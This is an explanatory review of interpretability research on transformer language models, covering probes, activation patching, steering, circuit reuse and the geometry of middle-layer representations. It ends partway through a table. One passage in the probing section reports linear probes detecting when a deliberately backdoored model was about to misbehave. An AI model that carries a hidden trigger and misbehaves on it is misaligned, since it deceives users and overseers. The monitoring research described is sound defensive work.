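# Middle-layer geometry and reusable circuit motifs in large language models

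## What are layers, representations and circuits, and how are claims about them tested?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. It does this in a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one before. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and OpenAI's older GPT-2 XL has 48. Each layer contains many components that run in parallel, and a whole model has thousands of them. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that studies what these components compute. Its researchers want to read what a model has represented about its input, or to change what the model does, and for either they first have to choose which layers to work on.

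Two lines of research aim to narrow that choice. The first is about geometry, where the middle layers seem to hold the representations that are most abstract and transfer best to new tasks. The second is about circuit motifs, which are small mechanisms or connection patterns. These seem to recur across tasks and models, so a researcher who has found one has some idea where to look for it again.

The support for either proposal depends on what its measurements can show, which a small example can illustrate. Given the prompts "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Japan is", a competent model continues with "Paris" and "Tokyo" respectively. The prompts differ only in the country's name, so somewhere inside the model that difference leads to a different answer.

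### Inside a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). We assume that each word in the two prompts is a single token. The model turns each token into a long vector and keeps one vector at each token position. This vector is called the residual stream. Each layer reads it and adds to it, so *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, describes it as a shared memory.

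Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention part has made its addition, and normalisation steps are left out. Unrolled over all the layers, the final vector equals the original token vector plus the sum of everything the components wrote. That additive form is what lets a researcher ask how much one component contributed.

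An attention head moves information between positions. It gives each earlier position a weight and uses these weights to copy a transformed version of the information there into the current position. It cannot read from later positions. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time. It expands the position's vector into a larger set of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each, and projects the result back to the original size. The units in the expanded set are called neurons. After the last layer, a fixed matrix called the unembedding converts the vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the model turns these scores into probabilities.

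At the last position both prompts have the same token, "is", so the residual stream there starts out identical in the two runs. An MLP layer processes each position separately, so it can't create a difference there on its own. The information that leads to Paris in one run and Tokyo in the other must therefore arrive through attention heads reading from the country's position. The architecture doesn't determine whether these heads move the country, with later layers looking up the capital, or the capital itself, which the model could have already looked up at the country's position.

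Models have different numbers of layers, so a label like "layer 28" means little across models. Relative depth gives a layer's position as a percentage of the stack. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) compares three models at 87.5% depth, which is layer 28 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B and layer 42 in GPT-2 XL. "Middle layers" loosely means those from about 30% to 80% depth. Relative depth is only a convention, and two models may be at different stages of processing at the same percentage.

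### Concepts as directions and as shapes

A representation is the vector, or the pattern of many vectors, that a model forms for its input at some layer. The linear representation hypothesis is the simplest account of how such a vector could encode a concept. Under this hypothesis, the concept corresponds to a direction $\phi$, the projection $\phi^\top h$ measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding more of $\phi$ pushes the model's behaviour towards the concept. In the example, a researcher could subtract the average activation for matching prompts about Japan from the average for many prompts about France, and treat the difference as a candidate direction. Barez and colleagues find good support for a weak form of the hypothesis, in which some concepts work this way, but substantial counterexamples to a strong form, in which every concept does.

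Days of the week are the standard counterexample to the idea that every feature is a single direction. If the days were placed along a line from Monday to Sunday, those two days would be at opposite ends, although they are neighbours. A circle puts every day next to both of its neighbours, but it needs two dimensions. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for such cases and found days of the week and months arranged in calendar order around circles. They count a feature as truly two-dimensional only if no rotation or shift of the plane splits it into two statistically independent features, or into two that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might well fail this test, since they could be two independent features. By intervening in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the researchers also found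 evidence that the models use the circles to do arithmetic on days and months.

It seems doubtful that points between weekdays on the circle have meanings of their own, such as late Monday evening for the point halfway between Monday and Tuesday. Engels and colleagues reported signs of this in Mistral 7B. Gupta and colleagues tested the idea more directly, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, and found little support for it, although the circular arrangement itself held up. When they moved an activation around the circle at constant speed at layer 2, the output barely changed near each weekday and changed quickly in between. Clock times shifted the representation by at most 6.3 degrees along the circle, while neighbouring days are at least 44 degrees apart, and phrases such as "very rainy" produced shifts of similar size. The same steering at layer 28, close to the output, gave a smoother response, so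 how continuous the circle looks depends partly on the layer at which one intervenes.

(Other measures describe the overall shape of the cloud of activations at a layer, without asking about any particular concept.)

Finding directions takes more than reading off neurons one by one, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, still a hypothesis, is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Researchers try to separate these directions by training a sparse autoencoder to rewrite each activation as $h \approx Dz$, where $D$ is a large dictionary of directions and $z$ is a list of coefficients, nearly all of them zero. Each dictionary direction is a candidate feature, which a person or another model labels by looking at the texts that activate it. A transcoder uses the same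 method to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so its features describe the layer's computation rather than the contents of the residual stream. Attribution graphs, which trace influence from feature to feature, build on transcoders. Both tools give only approximations. Barez and colleagues report that retraining a sparse autoencoder from a different random start often recovers fewer than half of the features. They also describe "absorption", in which a feature for words starting with S fails to activate on "short" because a feature specific to that word has taken over part of its direction. Given these problems, a feature labelled "France" is best treated as a hypothesis about the model.

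### What a probe can show

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property from a model's activations, usually with a linear formula, $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$. To use one here, the researcher would collect activations from one layer at the last position for many prompts about France and Japan, train the probe to tell the two countries apart, and test it on new prompts. If the probe does well, information about the country is available at that layer. Repeating this at every layer gives a curve of accuracy against depth, and much of the evidence about middle layers takes this form.

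The curve is easy to overinterpret. A probe placed on the country's own position would succeed at the first layer, where the vector encodes little more than the token's identity, but its success would not show how the model recalls capitals. Correlated properties cause a subtler problem. Each country has one capital, so a probe trained to predict the *capital* can score perfectly by identifying the country, whether or not the model has represented Paris yet. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) makes the same point about grammar, where a probe for grammatical category may be detecting the identity of the word.

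A powerful enough probe may compute a property itself instead of finding it in the model's representations. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, reports the common view that linear probes are safer for this reason. Researchers can check for this problem with a control task, in which they give the inputs random labels, train the same kind of probe on them, and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. A small gap suggests that the probe's accuracy came from its own capacity. Low accuracy does not show that the information is absent, because it may be present in a form that a simple probe cannot read.

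Even a probe that passes every check shows only that information is available in the model, which *What do your logits know?* (2026) distinguishes from causal use. The paper notes that the residual stream holds a lot of information beyond the next-token prediction, and later layers may never use what the probe found. Showing that information is available is still enough for some purposes, such as monitoring. Barez and colleagues describe linear probes that detected when a deliberately backdoored model was about to misbehave, with a score above 99% on a standard measure of discrimination (AUROC). A monitor of that kind needs only a reliable signal, but a researcher who wants to *change* the behaviour also needs to understand the mechanism behind it.

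### Patching: does the model use it?

Lincroft and colleagues distinguish observational methods, which read a model's internal state to show what it represents, from interventional methods, which alter that state to show what the model uses. Activation patching is the most precise interventional method, and it takes three runs. The researcher runs the France prompt and saves its activations, then runs the Japan prompt and records the answer. In the third run, the researcher repeats the Japan prompt but overwrites one activation with its counterpart from the France run. If the output moves from Tokyo towards Paris, that activation carried information that distinguishes the two prompts, in a form the rest of the model uses. The logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Tokyo" is a convenient measure of this shift.

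Two results are known in advance. Overwriting the whole stream at the country's position before the first layer is the same as retyping the prompt, so the answer must change. Overwriting the last position after the final layer copies in the finished answer. The place where the patch works must therefore move from the country's position to the last one somewhere between these two points, and the experiment measures the depth at which it moves. The researcher can then patch single heads or MLP layers to see which ones carry the information across, or use path patching, which alters only what one component passes to another.

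Patching can only find components whose activations differ between the two prompts. Both prompts here ask for a capital, so a component that registers "the question is about capitals" has nearly the same activation in both runs, and swapping it does nothing. Comparing "The capital of France is" with "The currency of France is" could reveal it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress this limit in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, and also show that the direction of the patch matters. If France is the normal case, copying an activation from the France run into the Japan run tests whether it is sufficient to restore "Paris". Copying from Japan into France tests whether the original activation was necessary to maintain "Paris". The two tests can give different results. If the answer depends on components A *and* B together, restoring only one does nothing, but corrupting either breaks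 the answer. If A *or* B is enough, restoring either one works, and corrupting only one does no harm.

The "or" case occurs in practice. Some models have backup heads, which take over when a researcher disables the head that normally does the job. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup restored about 70% of the lost effect, enough to make an important component look minor. *Information Flow Routes* (2024) lists this self-repair as a shortcoming of patching, along with the dependence of results on the researcher's choice of prompt templates. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that, in models of up to 6 billion parameters, varying the metric and the way the prompt is corrupted could also lead to different interpretations.

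### Ablation and steering

Ablation removes something and looks for damage. The crude version sets a component's output to zero; a milder one replaces it with its average over a dataset. Either is blunter than patching. If zeroing a head destroys "Paris", the head may have handled the country, or it may have handled the fact that the text is in English. A finer version removes a single direction $w$ from the activation,

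$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\|w\|^2}\,w,$$

which leaves everything perpendicular to $w$ alone. Researchers can take $w$ from a trained probe and so find out whether the model relies on what the probe detected. If the answer gets worse, that is evidence of use. If nothing changes, the model may still have used the information and had a second copy elsewhere.

Steering instead adds a chosen direction $v$ to $h$, giving $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. If $v$ is the average France activation minus the average Japan activation, a positive $\alpha$ on the Japan prompt should push the answer towards Paris. A related operation swaps two concepts and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. In one trial, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport. The model would have answered "Soccer", but it answered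 "Rugby" after the researchers swapped the directions for "Soccer" and "Rugby".

Successful steering shows that moving along $v$ can influence the output, but not that the model normally gets its answer that way. The push may disturb several features at once or work through a route that ordinary inputs never take. Barez and colleagues add that steering directions may fail on a different model or kind of text.

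### Circuits, and three senses of "reuse"

A circuit is a set of connected components that together produce a behaviour. The best-known one continues repeated sequences. Given the tokens A B C A B, a "previous-token head" writes a trace of each token into the position after it, so the position of C carries a trace of B. At the second B, an "induction head" in a later layer uses that trace to find C and copies it as the prediction. Few circuits are this simple. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour.

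When researchers say that a model "reuses" a circuit, they may mean any of three things.

In the strictest sense, reuse means that the *same components* serve two tasks in one model. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In one, the model must finish a sentence such as "Matthew and Robert had fun at the school. Robert gave a ring to" with the right name. In the other, it must give the colour of one object from a list. Among the top 2% of heads for each task, 25 of 32 (78%) were common to both. They acknowledge that they have no exact way to quantify overlap, and a different cut-off could well give a different figure. They also point to a published circuit for comparing numbers in GPT-2 Small that has essentially nothing in common with the names circuit, so overlap is not automatic.

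Reuse can also mean that *different components carry out the same algorithm*. Earlier researchers found the names circuit in GPT-2 Small, and Merullo and colleagues found it again in the larger GPT-2 Medium. In both models, the circuit detects the repeated name, suppresses attention to it and copies the remaining name, but the heads that do this are different. Barez and colleagues call convergence on the same algorithm weak universality, and consider it better supported than strong universality, the claim that the representations themselves converge.

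The loosest sense is the *same wiring pattern*, in which similar kinds of component feed one another in the same order, though the signals between them may differ. For example, in both the names and colours tasks, heads that detect a repeated word feed a group of intermediate heads, which influence where the final copying heads attend. The intermediate heads' signal marks what to ignore in the names task and what to copy in the colours task.

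The three kinds of reuse have different consequences for a researcher who wants to intervene on a model. Suppose a head moves information about the country to the last token position when the prompt asks for a capital. If the same head also does this when the prompt asks for a currency, disabling it will damage both abilities. If another model runs the same algorithm in different heads, the researcher knows which steps to look for but has to find where that model performs them. If only the wiring recurs, the researcher knows which connections to test first but still has to find out what information they carry.

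## How does the geometry of representations change from layer to layer?

If someone runs Llama-3-8B on 10,000 snippets of text and saves the last token's vector at every layer, each layer gives a cloud of 10,000 points in a 4,096-dimensional space. The cloud occupies far fewer than 4,096 dimensions. Geometric studies estimate how many it occupies and track how that number changes from layer to layer.

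Two common ways of counting give opposite results in the middle layers, where one peaks and the other falls to a deep minimum.

### Four measures of shape

Intrinsic dimension is a local count, the number of independent directions in which the cloud extends around a typical point. The TwoNN estimator needs only the distances $r_{i,1}$ and $r_{i,2}$ from each point $i$ to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the points have roughly constant density around $i$, the ratio $\mu_i = r_{i,2}/r_{i,1}$ exceeds $x$ with probability $x^{-d}$, where $d$ is the intrinsic dimension. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, gives the resulting estimate from $n$ points as

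$$\hat{d} = \frac{n}{\sum_i \log \mu_i}.$$

This works because the volume of a ball in $d$ dimensions grows as the $d$-th power of its radius. On a line, the second-nearest neighbour is typically twice as far away as the nearest. In 20 dimensions, a ball that is 3.5% wider has twice the volume, so the second neighbour is typically only 3.5% further away. Ratios close to 1 therefore point to a high dimension.

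TwoNN works at the smallest possible scale, where noise can hide the structure of the cloud, but at very large scales the cloud's curvature distorts the estimate. GRIDE, a generalised version, compares the distance to the $2k$-th neighbour with the distance to the $k$-th, and researchers vary $k$ to look for a range where the estimate is stable. For example, *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (2026) uses six neighbourhood sizes from 16 to 512 points in Qwen3-8B. The choice of scale seems to have little effect on where the peak falls. In *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026), changing $k$ moved the peak by at most four layers, in models whose curve was nearly flat over those layers.

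Effective rank and participation ratio are global counts. Put the vectors in the rows of a matrix $X$ with singular values $\sigma_j$. Then $\sigma_j^2$ is the total squared length of the vectors along the $j$-th principal direction, and $p_j = \sigma_j^2 / \sum_k \sigma_k^2$ is that direction's share. The two measures are

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j \log p_j\Big), \qquad \text{participation ratio} = \frac{1}{\sum_j p_j^2}.$$

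The expression inside the exponential is the spectral entropy. If 50 directions have equal shares, both measures equal 50, and if one direction has nearly everything, both are close to 1. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) defines a family of entropies that includes the logarithms of both measures, at orders 1 and 2. It reserves the name "effective rank" for a related quantity that is no larger than the exponential of the spectral entropy. In these studies, "compression" usually means low entropy.

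Curvature treats the tokens of one text as a path through activation space and measures how sharply the path turns. With $v_k = z_{k+1} - z_k$ for the step from token $k$ to the next, the average over a text of $L$ tokens is

$$\bar{C} = \frac{1}{L-2}\sum_{k=1}^{L-2} \arccos\left(\frac{v_{k+1}^\top v_k}{\|v_{k+1}\|\,\|v_k\|}\right).$$

A straight path has zero curvature. If every token's vector were an independent random draw in a high-dimensional space, the average angle between successive steps would be about 120 degrees, because each step would partly undo the one before it.

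### Expansion, then contraction

In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) applied TwoNN mainly to two families of transformers trained on proteins and images rather than ordinary text. ESM-2 fills in missing amino acids in protein sequences, and iGPT predicts images piece by piece. The researchers averaged the vectors over all positions, so each protein or image became one point.

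In both families, the intrinsic dimension of the data first rose and then fell. In ESM-2, it peaked within roughly the first third of the network, at about 20, 25 and 32 in models with 35 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters. It then fell to between 5 and 7, stayed there for more than half of the layers, and rose back towards its input value at the end. In iGPT, the peaks were similar, at 25 to 32, but the dimension then fell only to about 22, at around 40% depth. The two larger iGPT models then had a second, shallower peak.

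The model also rearranged its data most at the peak. In ESM-2, consecutive layers shared only about half of each protein's nearest neighbours during the first 40% of the network, but over 90% during the plateau in the larger models. Valeriani and colleagues then measured how often a point's neighbours belonged to the same category as the point, such as the same image class or the same superfamily of distantly related proteins. This proportion rose as the dimension fell, and was highest at the end of the first peak. They proposed that the model expands the data, compresses it into a meaningful form, and then decodes it to reconstruct the input.

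Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) did the corresponding study on text in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*. They used five 32-layer models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters: OPT, Llama-3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral. Each point cloud contained the last-token vectors of 10,000 sequences, each 20 tokens long, and they estimated its dimension with GRIDE.

They first found that intrinsic dimension peaks partway through the network. It was only in the tens throughout, but in four of the five models it rose from about layer 6 or 7 and had mostly fallen again by layer 20, a span from about 20% to 63% of the model's depth. In OPT the peak came later, at layers 17 to 23. All five models also had a second, usually smaller peak near the output.

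The second finding, from two controls, is that the peak requires both a trained model and coherent text. When the researchers shuffled the order of the tokens in each corpus, which keeps word frequencies but destroys grammar and meaning, the dimension stayed low throughout. Untrained models had no peak, and in Pythia's saved training checkpoints the peak grew and sharpened as training went on.

Third, models with an earlier peak predicted text better. The rank correlation between the onset of the peak and surprisal, the average prediction error, was 0.65 ($p = 0.01$). The height of the peak correlated more weakly with surprisal, at −0.46 ($p = 0.09$). This is the least secure of the five results because the 15 data points come from only five models on three corpora, and the three points from each model are hardly independent.

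The fourth finding concerns what the peak layers have in common. Cheng and colleagues took each point's nearest neighbour in one space $A$ and looked up its rank among the neighbours in another space $B$,

$$\Delta(A \to B) = \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i,j\,:\,r^A_{ij}=1} r^B_{ij}.$$

A value near 0 means that neighbours in $A$ are also neighbours in $B$, and a value near 1 means that $A$ is no better than chance at predicting $B$. Peak layers of different models predicted one another well. Within a model, they predicted neither the input layer nor later layers. Some pairs of layers outside the peak also matched across models, so a high dimension may be sufficient but not necessary for this agreement.

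The peak roughly separated layers that did poorly on linguistic probes from layers that did fairly well. Probes for sentence length and for the presence of particular words lost accuracy at or before the peak. Probes for scrambled word order, semantic oddity and implausible clause order reached their best accuracy, or close to it, within the peak. The accuracy of linear classifiers for sentiment and toxicity also levelled off there. These results are observational, and Cheng and colleagues call for experiments that ablate layers or constrain their dimension.

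They also noticed that their result is in tension with the earlier one. Valeriani and colleagues had found that meaning emerges during the contraction after the peak, whereas in the text models it seemed to emerge during the expansion. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the tests. A trained probe can succeed as soon as a property is readable from some direction, even if the representations vary more along many other directions. A nearest-neighbour test succeeds only when the property strongly affects overall distance, which becomes easier once the other variation has shrunk. The probes also stayed accurate after the peak, so the text results are compatible with representations that keep improving on the nearest-neighbour test while the dimension falls. The averaging over positions and the different kinds of data could also contribute.

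### Later measurements of the peak

The mid-depth rise has held up well since. Mabrok measured six small models on passages from WikiText, excluding the embedding layer, and found a rise and fall in all of them:

| Model | Dimensions of the residual stream | Layers | Peak intrinsic dimension (TwoNN) | Peak by a second estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 768 | 12 | 19.2 | 23.1 |
| OPT-125M | 768 | 12 | 19.5 | 25.0 |
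| Pythia-160M | 768 | 12 | 21.7 | 27.0 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 1,600 | 48 | 20.2 | 27.0 |
| OPT-1.3B | 2,048 | 24 | 20.9 | 29.1 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 16 | 22.1 | 29.8 |

The peaks fell at about 40–60% depth, for example at layer 20 of 48 in GPT-2 XL. By the final layer, the second estimator gave between 11 and 17 dimensions. Mabrok emphasises that the peak stays at 19 to 22 dimensions in spaces that differ almost threefold in size. However, the peak value of about 20 is less well supported than the shape of the curve. Each layer contributed only about 1,800 vectors, many of them from neighbouring tokens in the same passage, and neighbour-based estimators tend to come out too low when points are sparse. Estimates from the second estimator, which uses more neighbours, rise with model size within each family.

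Larger samples give the same shape. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) used last tokens from 50,000 sequences of 100 words and found a mid-layer peak in every model, with a second, late peak in OLMo, Pythia and Qwen. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) found broadly consistent curves in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, with most of the increase in the early layers. In *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), the dimension peaked in the "middle-to-deep region" at two model sizes and in five training checkpoints of an 8-billion-parameter model. That study excluded the embedding layer because repeated tokens have identical vectors there, and TwoNN assumes a continuous spread of points.

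### A valley in the same place

Skean and colleagues found the reverse with a measure that sounds very similar. At each layer, they computed the spectral entropy of the cloud formed by all the tokens of a *single* prompt. In Pythia-410M, a decoder that predicts text from left to right, the entropy dropped sharply in the middle layers and recovered towards the output. Across Pythia models from 14 million to 1 billion parameters, the dip was deeper in larger models, and it deepened during training.

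The pattern differed between kinds of model. BERT, which reads text in both directions, kept its entropy high at every layer, and the entropy of Mamba, which doesn't use attention, varied less from layer to layer. Among image transformers, entropy dipped in the middle layers of the one that predicts patches in sequence, but not in the four others. Skean and colleagues concluded that left-to-right prediction creates an information bottleneck in the middle layers, where the model discards noise and keeps important information. They linked this to the good performance of middle-layer embeddings on downstream tasks.

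So the middle layers appear to have both unusually many dimensions and unusually few. Both can be true, partly because the studies looked at different sets of representations. The last-token representations of 10,000 texts can be very diverse even if the token representations within any one text are concentrated in a few directions.

The measures would differ even on the same cloud. A cloud with 100 independent directions, each with variance 1, has a participation ratio of $100^2/100 = 100$. Adding a single direction with variance 99 raises the total variance to 199 and the sum of the squared variances to $100 + 99^2 = 9{,}901$, so the participation ratio falls to $199^2/9{,}901 \approx 4$. The effective rank falls less, to about 20, because the entropy gives more weight to the many small directions. A neighbour-based estimate may barely change, because around each point the cloud still extends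 in all 100 original directions, plus the new one.

A single point can supply that extra variance. In a sample of 1,000 tokens, one token whose vector is about 31 times the typical length and points in a new direction contributes as much squared length as the variance-99 direction above. TwoNN averages over all 1,000 points, so one unusual ratio barely changes its estimate. Transformers do contain such tokens, and many are far more extreme.

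(The measures can come apart in the other direction too. The weekday circle from Engels and colleagues is one-dimensional locally but needs two directions to contain it.)

### The outlying token

In many models, a few coordinates of the residual stream reach hundreds or thousands of times the typical value, usually at one position near the start of the text. These values, called massive activations, often occur at the beginning-of-sequence token, a marker that many models place before the text. The same position tends to be an attention sink, meaning that many heads direct most of their attention to it even though it has little meaning.

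Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, showed that the massive activation is enough to produce an entropy valley. Their proof is short. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's vector, $R$ the summed squared length of all the others, and $\theta_i$ the angle between token $i$ and the first. The largest squared singular value of $X$ is the most squared length that any one direction can capture. The first token's own direction captures all of $M$, plus whatever part of the other vectors happens to lie along it, so

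$$\sigma_1^2 \geq M + \alpha R, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i \neq 0}\|x_i\|^2\cos^2\theta_i.$$

Dividing by the total $M + R$ gives a minimum share for the top direction, $p_1 \geq (c+\alpha)/(c+1)$ with $c = M/R$, which limits the entropy from above. Suppose a prompt has 1,024 tokens and the first vector is 1,000 times as long as each of the others. Then the top direction has at least about 99.9% of the squared length, and the effective rank cannot exceed about 1.02, even if the other 1,023 vectors are perpendicular to one another.

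The measurements fit the theory closely. Across six models from 410 million to 8 billion parameters, run on 7,500 mathematics problems, entropy fell sharply at the layers where the first token's length jumped. The layer-to-layer changes in the two quantities had an average correlation of −0.9. Within each model, the jump occurred at the same layer whatever the input, such as layer 5 in Pythia-410M. In that model's middle layers, the measured entropy was nearly equal to its theoretical upper bound. In Gemma 7B, the first token is long from the beginning, and the model produces the same imbalance by shrinking the others.

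Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also ran an intervention on Llama-3-8B, deleting what the first layer's MLP adds at the first token and leaving everything else in place. The first token's vector then stayed within about twice the length of the others, the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 on the paper's scale instead of dropping to 0.02, and the attention sinks disappeared. Pythia-410M and Qwen2-7B build up the massive activation in several stages, and removing it at only one stage weakened the valley but did not eliminate it. In some models, sinks persisted after the compression had gone, so sinks and compression are less closely linked than length and entropy.

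### How much of the valley is abstraction?

The theorem doesn't constrain the tokens that carry the text. Their representations could become more abstract, become less abstract or stay the same, and the entropy of the whole matrix would still collapse once the first vector's norm was large enough. The outlier itself is unlikely to summarize the input. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that the massive activation keeps nearly the same size and direction across later layers and across inputs from different tasks, and a vector that is the same for every text carries no information about any particular text.

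Comparisons between models support the same conclusion. In *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), one or two principal components accounted for 50–90% of the mid-layer variance in models with very large activations at those depths, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B. Models without such activations needed hundreds of components at every depth. Llama-3-8B belongs to the second group, although Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found one of the most extreme first-token activations in that model. The two studies may have sampled different positions. Llama's input normally begins with a marker token, so an analysis of the words alone would miss an outlier there. Qwen and GPT-2 inputs usually begin with the first word, so the same analysis would include the outlier. If so, the representations of the words in Llama-3-8B are not strongly compressed in the middle layers.

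Massive activations may also explain one of Skean and colleagues' own results. They measured entropy after each part of a layer and found that the raw outputs of attention and MLP blocks were only mildly compressed. Entropy dropped markedly when the model added those outputs back to the residual stream, which they took as a sign that residual connections filter noise. But once a massive activation is written, it stays in the residual stream without later blocks having to produce it again, so it alone should produce the same pattern.

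So most of the valley's *depth* probably comes from the outlying token in the models researchers have checked. The ablation is strong but not quite decisive evidence, because removing the massive activation also removes the sinks, which changes how the remaining tokens exchange information. A cleaner test would run the model normally and exclude the first token only when computing the entropy.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest that the outlier controls how much tokens mix. In their account, early layers combine information broadly. From about 20% to 85% of depth, many heads attend to the first token, which contributes almost nothing, so those heads are effectively switched off. In the last layers, the other tokens' vectors catch up in length and attention becomes specific again. It is less clear whether a model needs a massive activation for this. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*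 (2026) cites evidence that removing massive activations can degrade a trained model, but it also cites a 1.4-billion-parameter model that other researchers trained without the usual outliers by changing the optimiser. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports that when models of 160 and 290 million parameters were given a separate protected channel for their answer, the outlier formed again inside that channel. The valley appears to be optional, since *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) describes a design with a reduced width partway through the network that avoids the mid-depth collapse. Through much of the network, its intermediate layers, decoded directly, gave the correct next token more probability than the standard model's did.

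Some evidence still points to a real change in the middle layers. Cheng and colleagues' peak does not depend on the outlier, because their point clouds contain only last tokens. The outlier also barely affects curvature, because the first token enters only one of the $L-2$ angles and the formula divides out the length of each step. Skean and colleagues found that paths through Pythia's middle layers became smoother during training, which a single long vector at the start of the text could not cause. They also found that repeating tokens in the prompt lowered mid-layer entropy further, so differences in entropy *between inputs* at one layer may still reflect the content, even if the overall level does not.

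However, the layer with the lowest entropy is a poor marker for where meaning is clearest. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026), entropy was lowest at around 40–60% depth, but representations separated cleanly by meaning, with fewer errors from shared vocabulary, only in later layers, where entropy was rising. By contrast, *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) got its best embeddings from layer 10 of a DNA sequence model, just before the first token's activation surged and entropy fell.

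## Do the middle layers hold the most useful information?

The most direct way to find a model's useful layers is to test every layer's representations on real tasks and compare the scores. Skean and colleagues did this for Pythia, Llama 3, Mamba, BERT and LLM2Vec (a version of Llama 3 adapted for embeddings), using 32 English tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB). An embedding is a single vector that represents a whole text, and the benchmark measures how well embeddings support tasks like classifying texts, grouping them by topic or judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

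In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one, and the best layer was often near the middle. Skean and colleagues report an average improvement of 2% to 16%, so the often-quoted 16% is the top of the range, not a typical gain. An earlier study, *Does Representation Matter?* (2024), measured an improvement of at least 2% in Pythia-410M, Mamba-130M and an LLM2Vec model.

These figures compare the last layer with whichever layer scored best. Even if all the layers were equally good, one of a few dozen would usually beat the last by luck, so the true advantage is probably somewhat smaller.

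Skean and colleagues suggest that the last layer does worse because it can become too specialised for the training objective, which for most language models is predicting the next token. The final vector has to produce that prediction through the unembedding matrix. After "The film was a complete waste of", it must favour "time" over other words. A sentiment classifier only needs the information that the review is negative, which may be easier to read a few layers earlier.

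If this explanation is right, earlier layers should help most on tasks that differ most from the training data. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, found this pattern in 15 image models. Across 18 datasets, the gain from probing the best location instead of the last layer had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the last layer's error rate. Some of that correlation is expected, because a high error rate leaves more room for improvement. Stronger evidence comes from a second experiment, in which the researchers trained classifiers on clean pictures and tested them on corrupted ones. The best depth moved earlier as the corruption got worse. Skean and colleagues tested their five image models only on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, which may explain why accuracy rose all the way to the last layer in four of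 them.

### Middle, or late but not last?

A layer outside the middle can outperform the last one. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* also scored every layer on MTEB, using Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two models trained to produce embeddings. On classification, retrieval and sentence similarity, scores generally rose through the early layers, stalled or fell at about 40–60% depth, and recovered near the end. Skean and colleagues would expect the best representations at that middle depth. The highest scores usually came from the last few layers, though not consistently from the last one.

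Odonnat and colleagues' results for language models, including Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3, fall between these two. They probed eight points inside each layer, such as the outputs of the attention and MLP parts, instead of only the residual stream at the end. Always using the second normalisation step at 60% depth recovered on average 86% of the gain available from the best location. This step rescales the residual stream just before it enters the MLP. They chose this location after seeing which ones did well, so the figure could be lower on new models.

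The normalisation step may help because it rescales every vector before averaging, which would remove most of the influence of the outlying first token. Odonnat and colleagues averaged the vectors of all the tokens in a text, and one enormous vector could dominate that average. They excluded special tokens, but in Qwen the outlier is usually an ordinary word. If this explanation is right, part of the apparent advantage of one location over another comes from how the researcher combines the vectors rather than from what the model represents.

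### Task, training objective and readout

In *Reading Between the Layers*, Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) varied these choices systematically. They trained probes on every layer of 25 models, using 13 datasets, and compared several readouts, which are ways of turning a text's many token vectors into one. Mean pooling averages the vectors, while a last-token readout keeps only the final one. A CLS readout uses the vector of a special token that BERT-style models place at the start of the text to collect information about the whole. For tasks that compare two sentences, they also tested a readout that combines the two sentences' averages.

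Each of the 617 runs combines one model, dataset, readout and type of probe. The table gives the share of runs whose best layer was in each third of the model.

| | Runs | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
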